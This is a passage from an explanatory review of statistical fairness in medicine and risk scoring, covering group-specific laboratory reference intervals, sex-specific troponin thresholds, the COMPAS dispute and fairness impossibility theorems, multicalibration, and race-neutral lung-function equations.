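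The rules give the same answer for the bottom row, where a healthy member of the higher group is more than twelve times as likely to get a "high" result as a healthy member of the lower group. The common limit is 2.68 SDs above the lower group's mean, while that group's own limit would be 1.96 SDs above it. A person in the lower group could therefore have a result up to 0.72 SD above the range for their healthy peers and still have it marked normal.

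For a gap of half an SD, whether to set separate intervals depends on which factor the laboratory chooses. Working backwards from Lahti's percentages gives separate intervals once the gap reaches about 0.63 SD and a common interval up to about 0.24 SD. The upper threshold is close to the 0.645 SD implied by Harris and Boyd's later factor. So for groups of equal size and spread, the two methods nearly agree, and the main disagreement is over gaps between a quarter and two thirds of an SD.

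Now suppose the higher group makes up only a tenth of the population and the gap is still 0.5 SD. The common limit then lies close to the majority's own limit, with 2.1 per cent of the majority above it and 6.2 per cent of the minority. A gap that was marginal between equal groups now plainly calls for separate intervals. As in the kidney regressions, the population shares determine which group bears the error. Lahti, Hyltoft Petersen and Boyd showed in 2002 that the critical gap shrinks dramatically as the groups become less equal in size. They therefore want laboratories to weight their volunteers by each group's share of the population. A study that recruited equal numbers from a majority and a minority and pooled them without weights would make the common interval look fairer to the minority than it will be in use.

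### When the label stands in for something else

None of these calculations shows that the groups are divided by the right characteristic. Ichihara and Boyd describe a study of 420 healthy people in which women had clearly higher levels of immunoglobulin G (IgG), the most common antibody in the blood. Non-smokers also had higher levels than smokers, and far fewer of the women smoked. When the researchers compared women with men separately among smokers and non-smokers, the difference disappeared in both groups, so sex had been a proxy for smoking.

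A laboratory that split this test by sex would have harmed patients. The men's interval would have been lower because many men smoke, so a healthy man who had never smoked could have received a "high" result. This is the practical reason for wanting a physiological basis for separate intervals as well as a statistical difference.

Ichihara's own method is meant to include the correction. It uses a nested analysis of variance, which divides the total variation into layers, for example between cities, between the sexes within a city, between age bands within each sex, and between individuals. The SD ratio is the SD for one layer divided by the SD between individuals, and a large ratio is a reason to set separate intervals. With two groups, the ratio is the gap between their means, in SDs, divided by √2, so gaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 SD give ratios of 0.18, 0.35 and 0.71.

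In a survey of 580 people, Ichihara's group set separate intervals when the ratio was above 0.4. In a later, much larger survey, it lowered the cut-off to 0.3 because this better reproduced the separate intervals for men and women that laboratories already used. Under the lower cut-off, groups half an SD apart get separate intervals instead of a common one. Because the cut-off was chosen to match existing practice, agreement between the method and that practice is not evidence for either.

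The two schools make fair criticisms of each other. Lahti found that the SD ratio gave inconsistent answers in some model cases, and it also has the weakness of judging limits by overall differences between groups. Ichihara and Boyd reply that counting people outside the limits relies on the extremes, which are the least stable part of the data, and copes badly with several small subgroups. The SD ratio can handle many groups while adjusting for smoking. It seems best suited to finding which label matters, and the count to deciding whether that label justifies separate intervals.

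### How many people each group needs

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American body whose guidelines laboratories follow internationally, sets a minimum of 120 healthy people for each interval. Its guideline EP28-A3c was still the reference document in 2018, when *Indirect methods for reference interval determination* (Jones, Haeckel and colleagues) reviewed the field for the international federation of clinical chemistry. *Are the common reference intervals truly common?* (2004) reports that CLSI, under its earlier name, NCCLS, had recommended the Harris–Boyd method. The paper applied that method and Lahti's to people grouped by country of residence, using data from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The present CLSI guideline offers both methods.

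Under Lahti's rule, a difference of two people in a sample of 120 from a group can decide whether that group gets its own reference interval. If three of them (2.5 per cent) lie above the common upper limit, the group can share the common interval. Four (3.3 per cent) is a marginal result, and five (4.2 per cent) calls for a separate interval.

Ichihara and Boyd simulated the same problem. With 120 people, the 95 per cent margin of error on the upper limit is about 0.39 SD, which is as large as the gap that calls for separate intervals under Harris and Boyd's original rule. With 400 people the margin falls to 0.2 SD, and they recommend 400 people for each subgroup. Separate intervals for men and women would then require 800 volunteers, and dividing each sex into four decades of age would require 3,200.

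When a laboratory gives a group its own reference limits, it removes a systematic error but adds a random one, which is largest for the smallest groups. If the laboratory can recruit only 60 members of a minority, the new limits may be less accurate for that group than the common ones they replace.

Jones and colleagues recommend a cheaper source of data, the millions of results that laboratories already hold from routine care. Statistical methods can pick out the results of the healthy majority, although undetected disease may still distort the limits. With so many results, laboratories can also vary the limits smoothly with age instead of using age bands, so a child's limits need not jump on a birthday. The approach mostly fails for ethnicity, because routine laboratory databases rarely record it. Laboratories can therefore partition cheaply by sex and age, which they already record, whether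 or not these matter most for a given test.

### Do separate limits help patients?

The discussion so far concerns healthy people and assumes that the laboratory can identify them. Jones and colleagues warn against confusing a reference interval with a clinical decision limit, which researchers usually set by studying what happens to patients. In the diagnosis of heart attacks, however, a reference limit serves as the decision limit, so researchers have been able to test separate limits for different groups in practice.

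Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Doctors call it myocardial injury when troponin exceeds the 99th centile, the level that 99 in 100 healthy people stay below. High-sensitivity tests can measure the small amounts in healthy blood, and they show that the 99th centile is about twice as high in men as in women. On one widely used test, it is 34 nanograms per litre for men, 16 for women and 26 for both sexes combined. Under the combined limit, a woman with a result of 20 counts as normal, although her result is higher than nearly all healthy women's.

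The High-STEACS trial introduced separate troponin limits for women and men in ten Scottish hospitals. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for each sex. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals are randomly assigned to adopt the new method early or late. All ten ran both an older and a high-sensitivity troponin test on each patient throughout. At first, doctors saw only the older result, with a single limit of 40 or 50 for everybody. After the switch, they saw only the new result, with limits of 16 for women and 34 for men. Because the laboratories had both results, the researchers could identify the same kind of patient before and after the change.

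Of 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack or related emergency, 47 per cent were women. The new test and limits increased the number of women identified with myocardial injury by 42 per cent, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6 per cent, from 5,068 to 5,369. Myocardial injury has many causes, and the increase in identified heart attacks was smaller. Specialists reviewed the records and attributed the injury to a type 1 heart attack, which starts in a diseased coronary artery, in 32 per cent of the newly identified women whose cases they could settle, compared with 52 per cent of the women the older test had already identified.

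Still, within a year, 13 per cent of the newly identified women had a further heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 2 per cent of women below the limit. But the new limits did not improve outcomes. Among all women with injury, 18 per cent had such an event before the switch and 17 per cent after it. The hazard ratio, adjusted for differences between the patients, was 1.11 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33), so the data are consistent with either a small benefit or a moderate harm. In men the rate fell from 18 to 15 per cent, with a hazard ratio of 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01).

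One likely reason is that women received less treatment than men after diagnosis. After the switch, 15 per cent of women with injury had a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 34 per cent of men, and 16 per cent of women were newly prescribed a statin, compared with 26 per cent of men. Some of this gap was appropriate, because more of the women had injury from causes that these treatments do not address. But even among patients with a confirmed type 1 heart attack, 53 per cent of women had their coronary arteries examined by angiography, compared with 73 per cent of men.

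The trial also changed the test and the limits at the same time. The 1,470 newly identified women included at least 569 with results above 26, whom the new test would have identified even with a single limit for both sexes. Much of the 42 per cent rise therefore came from the more sensitive test. The women between 16 and 26 had about the same risk of a later event as the newly identified women above 26, which is the trial's best evidence for the lower limit. It doesn't show that men need a higher limit, which would require evidence that a man with a result of 20 is at lower risk than a woman with the same result.

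Rubini Giménez, Koechlin and colleagues (2025) compared a common limit with separate limits for women and men on the same test in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*. They studied 7,137 patients with suspected heart attacks in several countries. Two cardiologists settled each diagnosis twice, once with the common limit and once with the separate ones. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a heart attack whose first result exceeds the limit, and specificity is the share of patients without one whose first result does not.

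| | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Specificity, women | Specificity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit | 77% | 79% | 93% | 94% |
| Separate limits | 85% | 74% | 91% | 95% |

The common limit worked about equally well for both sexes, while the separate limits created a gap of eleven percentage points in sensitivity. In this sample, the separate limits would have flagged roughly 40 more women with heart attacks at the first blood test and 55 fewer men. The final diagnosis changed for only 27 patients, partly because doctors repeat the test and look for a change from the patient's first value. Of these patients, 12 women gained a diagnosis of heart attack and 15 men lost one. Rubini Giménez and colleagues conclude that a common limit is better.

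Separate 99th centiles equalise the share of *healthy* men and women above the limit, but emergency patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack are often not healthy. Kidney disease or a weak heart may raise their troponin, and these conditions may not be equally common in both sexes. Equal shares among healthy people also don't ensure that troponin rises equally in men and women who do have heart attacks. A partition can therefore fully satisfy Lahti's rule and still make a test's accuracy less equal between the groups of patients who take it.

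Cardiologists have nevertheless moved towards separate limits. Four international heart organisations issued the Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction in August 2026. It uses the 99th centile for the patient's own sex to define myocardial injury (summarised in Nedungadi, *Top Things to Know*, 2026). The American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) gives the aim as better diagnostic accuracy, particularly in women. According to HCPLive (2026), the task force behind the definition holds that common limits systematically miss injury in women. This is partly true by definition, because if every woman above the women's limit has an injury, a higher limit must miss some injuries. But High-STEACS found no sign that those women benefited from the diagnosis.

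A Canadian trial, CODE-MI, addresses that question more directly. Its design paper, *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2020), describes 30 hospitals that already use high-sensitivity tests with a common limit and switch, in random order, to a lower limit for women. Men keep the common limit, so the trial tests the effect of lowering the women's limit but not whether raising the men's would do harm. The registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Hs-cTn* gives an enrolment of 24,000 and a completion date of March 2025. In May 2026, another copy of the entry, on the website Syfrah, still listed the design paper as the trial's only publication.

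## Can one score be calibrated and still treat groups equally?

Separate troponin limits made false alarms equally common among healthy men and healthy women, but missed a larger share of men's heart attacks. A similar conflict caused a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire has no question about race. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants with a high-risk rating, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in the data and showed that they are connected.

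### Three criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, reduces them to three. Let R be the score, G the group label and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Criterion | Formula | What must be the same in every group |
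|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ G | the spread of scores |
| Separation | R ⊥ G, given Y | the spread of scores among people with the same outcome |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ G, given R | how often the event happens among people with the same score |

For a yes-or-no test, independence means the test flags the same share of each group. Even a perfect test fails this if the condition is more common in one group. Separation means the groups have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity. Sufficiency means flags are correct equally often in each group, and so are all-clears. In effect, ProPublica was asking for separation and Northpointe for sufficiency.

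The medical disputes involve the same criteria. Some people want two patients with equally good kidneys to get the same estimate, which is separation. Others want an estimate of 55 to mean the same kidney function in every patient, which is sufficiency. Lahti's rule for reference intervals counts healthy people outside the limits, so it measures false positives but not sensitivity.

Calibration within groups is slightly stricter than sufficiency. It requires that for every score *r* and group *g*,

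P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r

Sufficiency requires only that the left-hand side be the same in every group. A COMPAS score of 7 can satisfy sufficiency but cannot be calibrated, because it is not a probability. If 55 per cent of the people with a 7 reoffend in each group, we can relabel the score 0.55, and relabelling every score this way produces calibration within groups. Because the two properties are close, Chouldechova and others use "calibration" for what this table calls sufficiency. But Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a score of one minus the true risk satisfies sufficiency without being calibrated, and it gives the riskiest people the lowest scores.

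### Why false positive rates follow base rates

Take a group of N people with a base rate of *p*. A test with sensitivity TPR (for "true positive rate") correctly flags p × TPR × N of them. Its precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition gives the false positive rate:

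FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This is Chouldechova's identity, which holds for any test because it follows from the definitions of the four quantities. Suppose a test has 60 per cent precision and 80 per cent sensitivity in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 20 and 40 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 320 |
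| Wrongly flagged | 107 | 213 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 13% | 36% |

A healthy member of group B is 2.7 times as likely to get a false alarm, although the test is equally precise and sensitive in both groups. Group B has more correct flags, so at equal precision it also has more false ones, and it has fewer healthy people to receive them.

Lowering group B's false positive rate to 13 per cent at the same precision would mean finding only 30 per cent of the people in B who have the condition, and missing 280 of them instead of 80. A better test for group B could keep sensitivity at 80 per cent and cut false flags to 80. But then a flag would be right 80 per cent of the time in group B and 60 per cent in group A, which violates sufficiency.

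In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. If the tool had equal precision and sensitivity for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Most of the remaining gap arose because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

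### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class: people who have the condition get the same average score in each group
- balance for the negative class: people who do not have it get the same average score in each group

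A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The core of the proof is short. Let *a* be the average score of people with the condition and *b* the average score of people without it. The two balance conditions make *a* and *b* the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so in each group

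p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the right-hand side traces a straight line from *b* to *a*. If the groups have different base rates, this line must equal *p* at two points, and therefore everywhere. So *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, which means everyone with the condition scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

If the base rates are equal, there is only one equation to satisfy. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can almost meet the three conditions only if the base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. The theorem applies to doctors' and judges' estimates as much as to software.

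However, *Classification* notes that separation and sufficiency need not conflict when sufficiency applies to the score and separation applies to the decision. A clinic or court can keep a calibrated score and equalise the error rates of its decisions by setting a separate threshold for each group, so that the group label affects the threshold instead of the estimate. If the score ranks people more accurately in one group than in the other, some decisions must also be made at random.

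Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated what equalising false positive rates would require for defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida. They assumed that the best policy with a single threshold was to detain everyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of violent reoffending. The best policy that equalised these rates would instead set the threshold at 17 per cent for White defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. A White defendant with a 20 per cent risk would then be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk would be released.

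### When a group-blind score is miscalibrated

A thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) shows how calibration can require the group label. People in two rooms each hold a coin. Every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and every coin in room B has a 30 per cent chance, but the coins look alike. A score that ignores the room must give everyone the same number. If the rooms are equally full, the best number is 20 per cent, which is right on average but 10 percentage points too high in room A and 10 too low in room B.

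As with the refitted kidney equation, when any model's inputs leave out a label that still predicts the outcome, the best score for people with the same inputs is an average across the groups. That score is wrong for each group if their true risks differ. Errors for different inputs could cancel out among people with the same score, but this isn't guaranteed.

COMPAS scores are miscalibrated by sex. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50 per cent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of men. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. A judge who applies one cut-off to these scores will detain some women while releasing men who are more dangerous. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women.

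Group-aware and group-blind models sometimes give nearly the same scores, because the other inputs reveal the group. *Classification* describes a standard model that predicts income from American census data. The model was close to calibrated for both sexes and for the three largest racial groups, although it wasn't designed to be. According to the chapter, this generally happens only if the model can detect group membership, from the group label or from other inputs.

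### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a clinic gives every member of group A a score of 20 per cent and every member of group B a score of 40 per cent, without examining anyone. If those scores match the groups' actual rates, they are perfectly calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the clinic would treat everyone in B and nobody in A. So scores can be calibrated within groups even when they are based only on group membership.

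A coarse score can also do harm without using the group label. Corbett-Davies and Goel give redlining as an example, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers in the north of a city default and 30 per cent in the south, where most Black applicants live. Within each district, Black and White applicants default equally often, so a bank that scores people by district alone has calibrated scores for both races. But half of the southern applicants may have steady jobs and a default rate of 10 per cent, while the other half default at 50 per cent. If the bank lends only to people with scores below 20 per cent, it turns away the southerners with steady jobs, who are no more likely to default than the average northerner.

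*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) develops *multicalibration*, a stricter condition meant to catch such cases. The developer lists many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60 with steady jobs, and the score must be calibrated in all of them, within a small tolerance. In the bank's case, adding "southerners with steady jobs" to the list exposes the problem, because their score is 30 per cent and their default rate is 10 per cent.

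A developer can reach multicalibration by repeated correction. The developer finds a listed group and a score at which the predicted and observed rates differ by more than the tolerance, changes those people's scores to the observed rate, and searches again. If these people make up a share *w* of the population and their scores were off by *d*, the correction lowers the average squared error by w × d². The error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and each correction covers at least 1 per cent of the population, it ends within 10,000 corrections. The 2017 paper proves that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the description of the groups.

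Multicalibration therefore forces a model to use differences between groups that a coarse score would hide, but only if those groups are on the list. Someone has to think of "southerners with steady jobs", or choose a collection broad enough to include them, and the bank must have data on jobs. If race is on the list and still predicts the outcome, the corrections make the model group-aware. The impossibility theorem still applies to the listed groups, because a multicalibrated score is calibrated within each of them.

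### The dispute over which criterion matters

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the group label if it helps, and then applying one threshold to everybody. Detaining a defendant always has a cost *c*, and with probability *r* it prevents a crime, which is worth *b*, so detention is worthwhile if *r* × *b* exceeds *c*. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50 per cent. A court that doesn't use a single threshold could switch to one and prevent as much crime while detaining fewer people.

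They distrust error rates because these depend on people nowhere near the threshold. Suppose the police start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release all of them because their risk of violence is low. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, although the policy has helped none of them. The same would happen with groups A and B if the clinic tested another 1,000 obviously healthy members of group B and flagged none of them. Group B's false positive rate would fall from 36 to 13 per cent, the same as group A's, but the same 213 people would still get false alarms.

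Discarding information can also equalise false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this with the Broward County data by gradually making the scores worse at distinguishing low-risk from high-risk Black defendants. At first, a Black defendant who reoffended had a 76 per cent chance of scoring higher than one who did not. Once the false positive rates of Black and White defendants were equal, that chance had dropped to 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that random scores would give.

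This is a strong case against equal error rates as a target, but it relies on knowing the outcome. Courts have no equivalent of measured GFR, because they observe arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the police may arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offence. A score calibrated to arrests can then overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit a crime, and a calibration check will not reveal this because it uses the same arrest records.

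Using a single threshold also means assuming that an error does the same harm to everyone and that people agree on the goal. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the 2018 paper, compare diabetes screening with college admissions. Anyone who wants a diabetes test can have one, so a good policy can weigh each patient's own benefits and drawbacks. College places are scarce, and people disagree about how to weigh diversity against academic preparation. They show that several formal fairness criteria would lead a college to admit a class that is both less diverse and less prepared than it could have had. They conclude that we should judge a policy by its consequences in each setting.

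In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) objects that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat them. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the example with groups A and B, the false negative rate is 20 per cent in both, so the ratio of the rates is 0.7 in A and 1.8 in B. The test errs towards missing the condition in A and towards false alarms in B. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself.

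The ratio is hard to interpret as a sign of a problem with the data. The difference between 0.7 and 1.8 comes entirely from the base rates, so an auditor would have to work out how much of a gap the base rates explain before suspecting the data. Even then, the base rates may result from injustice, and the auditor could not tell from the ratio whether they do.

However, Hellman and her opponents agree about models that use group membership. She suggests that unstable housing might predict reoffending among White defendants but not among Black defendants. If so, a model that takes race into account can avoid penalising Black defendants for unstable housing. She argues that American law restricts this use of race less than many developers assume.

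Hedden goes further than Corbett-Davies and Goel and argues that a perfectly fair system can have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. In the main version of his example, people are assigned coins and rooms at random, and each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that chance as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50 per cent.

| | Room A | Room B |
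|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Yet it ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. Long (2021), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and objects that people who speak of a "trade-off" assume that both criteria measure something important.

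*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden that its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system. But it holds that Hedden's argument doesn't cover most systems now in use, and that the criteria might still be necessary for some of them. One important difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance, while a risk model gives a person the average for people with similar records. How good that average is depends on what people chose to record.

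Suppose we change the example so that the ten coins in room B labelled 60 per cent are really five that always land heads and five that do so 20 per cent of the time, and whoever labelled them didn't bother to test them separately. The scores are still calibrated, and the expected error rates are the same as before. But people in room B now have a complaint, because someone measured their coins less carefully. Neither calibration nor the higher error rate can distinguish this case from Hedden's, but the higher error rate gives us a reason to check how carefully the coins were measured. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, which puts him closer to Hellman than his conclusion suggests.

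### Choosing a criterion in medicine

Medical societies have revised their race-based formulas with little reference to this debate. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, examined seven of their policy documents, including the kidney task force's report. None cited the fairness literature or used its terms. Fairness researchers rarely cited medical journals either, which received only 1.3 per cent of the citations in three years of papers from a leading fairness conference. Adibi and Sadatsafavi add that studies comparing lung-function scores with patients' later health had used a test close to sufficiency long before computer scientists formalised it. But they think clinical research has been less efficient because it has neglected the impossibility theorem. When a study finds equal calibration and then reports unequal error rates as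 a separate defect, those error rates may only reflect a difference in base rates.

Two medical papers from 2026 favour separation. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue that when care is scarce, a score should be judged by whether it puts the sickest patients first. They take pairs of patients from different groups and measure how often the one who has the predicted event sooner had the higher score. This can show that a model systematically ranks one group too low, which checking each group separately would miss. But like the false positive rate, this measure can differ between groups with different base rates even when every score is accurate.

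A perfectly calibrated score, as defined here, cannot put patients in entirely the wrong order. If 30 per cent of the patients who scored 0.3 have the event, and 20 per cent of those who scored 0.2 do, the patients who scored 0.3 are at higher risk. Wang and colleagues also claim that a perfectly calibrated score can put patients in entirely the wrong order, but this is true only if calibration means sufficiency, as the backwards score shows.

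Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, use only the part of separation that concerns sensitivity. Their model predicts which patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure, and they argue that missing such a patient is far worse than a false alarm. Among patients who did progress, they compare each minority group's average predicted risk with a reference group's, and penalize the model during training when the minority group's average is lower. This in effect pushes the model towards Kleinberg's balance for the positive class. In data from American primary care, the penalty made the model substantially fairer by this measure for several racial and ethnic groups, with no appreciable loss of overall fit.

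The method uses group labels during training but does not need them as inputs afterwards, so two patients with the same medical data can get the same prediction whatever their race. But if a group's predictions were already calibrated, raising them to find more cases makes them too high. This may be acceptable for deciding whom to refer to a specialist, but a patient who asks about their own risk needs the calibrated prediction.

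## Should a person be compared with their own group when its average may reflect harm?

In a breathing test, the patient blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out. As with a haemoglobin test, the doctor must compare this direct measurement with a norm, the typical result of healthy people who resemble the patient. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe the equations behind such norms as predicting a counterfactual, the amount of air this patient would blow out with healthy lungs. Nobody can measure that amount in a person whose lungs may be diseased, so doctors cannot check a norm the way they can check a kidney estimate against measured GFR.

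Healthy Black Americans blow out less air, on average, than healthy White Americans of the same age, sex and height. If the difference is harmless, comparing a Black patient with White people makes healthy lungs look diseased. If it comes from polluted air, dangerous work or poverty, comparing the patient with other Black people makes damage look normal.

### From a volume to a z-score

Spirometry has two main results. The forced expiratory volume in one second (FEV1) is the air a person blows out in the first second, and the forced vital capacity (FVC) is the total. Both vary so much with age, sex and height that laboratories convert them, either to a percentage of the predicted value or to a z-score, which gives the distance from the predicted value in standard deviations. The equations of the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, supply three numbers for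 each kind of person: the median M, the spread S as a fraction of the median, and the skewness L. Then

z = ((measured / M)^L − 1) / (L × S)

If L is 1, this is the measured value minus M, all divided by S × M. Laboratories usually call a z-score below −1.64 abnormal. By definition, 5 per cent of the healthy reference group score below that.

Physicians for a National Health Program, an American doctors' organisation, gives an example from an older race-specific equation. For a six-foot man of 40, an FEV1 of 3.5 litres is 91 per cent of the predicted value if he is Black and 78 per cent if he is White. The predicted values are therefore about 3.85 and 4.49 litres. Assuming no skew and a standard deviation of 13 per cent of the predicted value, the z-scores are −0.7 and −1.7, so the same result counts as normal for a Black man and abnormal for a White man.

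### Who counted as healthy

*Multi-Ethnic Reference Values for Spirometry for the 3–95 Year Age Range* (Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2012) presents the race-specific equations known as GLI-2012, derived using existing data from 74,187 people who had never smoked and had no symptoms. These criteria still include someone who has smaller lungs from growing up beside a busy road but has never noticed. If such childhoods are more common in one group, they lower that group's norm.

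Quanjer and colleagues formed their groups partly by checking which datasets fitted together. Their "Caucasian" group includes Mexican Americans, Brazilians and Tunisians. The line between "North East Asian" and "South East Asian" runs through China, along the Huaihe River and the Qinling Mountains. The "Black" group consists of 3,545 African Americans and nobody from Africa. They left out 17,341 people from India, Pakistan, Iran, Oman, the Philippines and South Africa because the datasets were too small or did not fit with the others. They lost another 63,031 records because France bans recording ethnicity. For everyone outside the four groups, they offered a fifth equation, "Other", which averages the four groups' equations.

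Researchers long assumed that differences in lung function between groups came from build, because people of the same height can differ in leg and chest length. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 6,984 Americans by adding sitting height to the equation. Precision improved slightly, but the differences between groups remained. The social explanation is also incomplete. *Explaining ethnic disparities in lung function among young adults* (Saad, Patel and colleagues, 2017) compared White and South Asian students in Britain whose parents had similar social and economic backgrounds, and still found a difference in FVC. However, this was a pilot study of only 112 students, and parents' backgrounds are a rough guide to the quality of the air their children breathe.

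### What an average of four groups assumes

In 2022 the GLI produced a single equation for everybody, GLI-Global, from the same data. According to the European Respiratory Society, the developers weighted the data so that each racial and ethnic group contributes equally to the predicted values. One African American in the sample therefore counts about 16 times as much as one "Caucasian". The European society and the American Thoracic Society now recommend only this equation.

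When researchers refitted the kidney equation without race, the make-up of their sample determined how the error was divided between the groups. The developers of GLI-Global chose the make-up themselves, a quarter for each group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi asked what this choice implies about the causes of the Black–White gap. They start by splitting each person's lung function into two parts:

lung function = ideal lung function − deficit

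The deficit is what the person has lost through harmful social and environmental exposures. The average gap between White and Black people then has two possible sources, a difference in ideal lung function and a difference in deficits. Let φ be the share that comes from deficits:

φ = (average Black deficit − average White deficit) / gap

If φ is 0, exposures do not contribute to the gap, and the Black norm is right for Black patients. If φ is 1, they account for all of it, and Black people with the same exposures as White people would match the White norm. For values in between, the right norm lies a fraction φ of the way from the Black norm to the White one. GLI-Global also lies somewhere between the two, so we can work out which φ would justify it:

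implied φ = (GLI-Global norm − Black norm) / (White norm − Black norm)

Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated this for the 2,089 Black adults in NHANES, an American health survey. They moved the Black norm for FEV1 towards the White norm in steps until the resulting z-scores matched those from GLI-Global as closely as possible. The match was closest when the norm had moved 62 per cent of the way. For Asian adults, the figure was 39 per cent. An earlier analysis of the same survey had attributed only 26 per cent of the Black–White gap and 7 per cent of the Asian–White gap to social determinants of health.

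For the man with an FEV1 of 3.5 litres, the choice of φ has these effects:

| Share of the gap treated as harm | Predicted FEV1 | His result as a percentage of predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (Black norm) | 3.85 litres | 91% |
| 26% | 4.01 litres | 87% |
| 62% | 4.24 litres | 82% |
| 100% (White norm) | 4.49 litres | 78% |

The 62 per cent figure depends on which groups the developers averaged to produce the equation, not on evidence about what causes the gap in lung function. If they had averaged only Black and White people, weighting each group equally, the implied share would be 50 per cent. Adding a third equally weighted group with the same lung function as White people would raise it to 67 per cent.

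The 26 per cent is also uncertain, because the analysis can count only the exposures that a survey recorded, and a survey of adults is unlikely to capture much of what they breathed as children. GLI-Global may therefore overcorrect by less than the two figures suggest. But it still involves an assumption about social causes, because every norm between the Black and the White one implies some value of φ.

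### Can later illness show which norm is right?

A race-specific norm compares each person with their own group, so healthy people's z-scores have about the same distribution in every group. The fairness literature calls this property independence. Under GLI-Global, Black people score lower on average, so the score carries information about race even though the equation does not use it. But the scores come closer to sufficiency, meaning that the same score implies the same outlook for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite Burney and Hooper's 2012 finding that Black and White people with the same FVC have the same risk of death.

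If two groups have different death rates, no norm can both make equal scores mean equal risk and give the groups the same distribution of scores. A norm that did both would imply that the groups had the same overall death rate.

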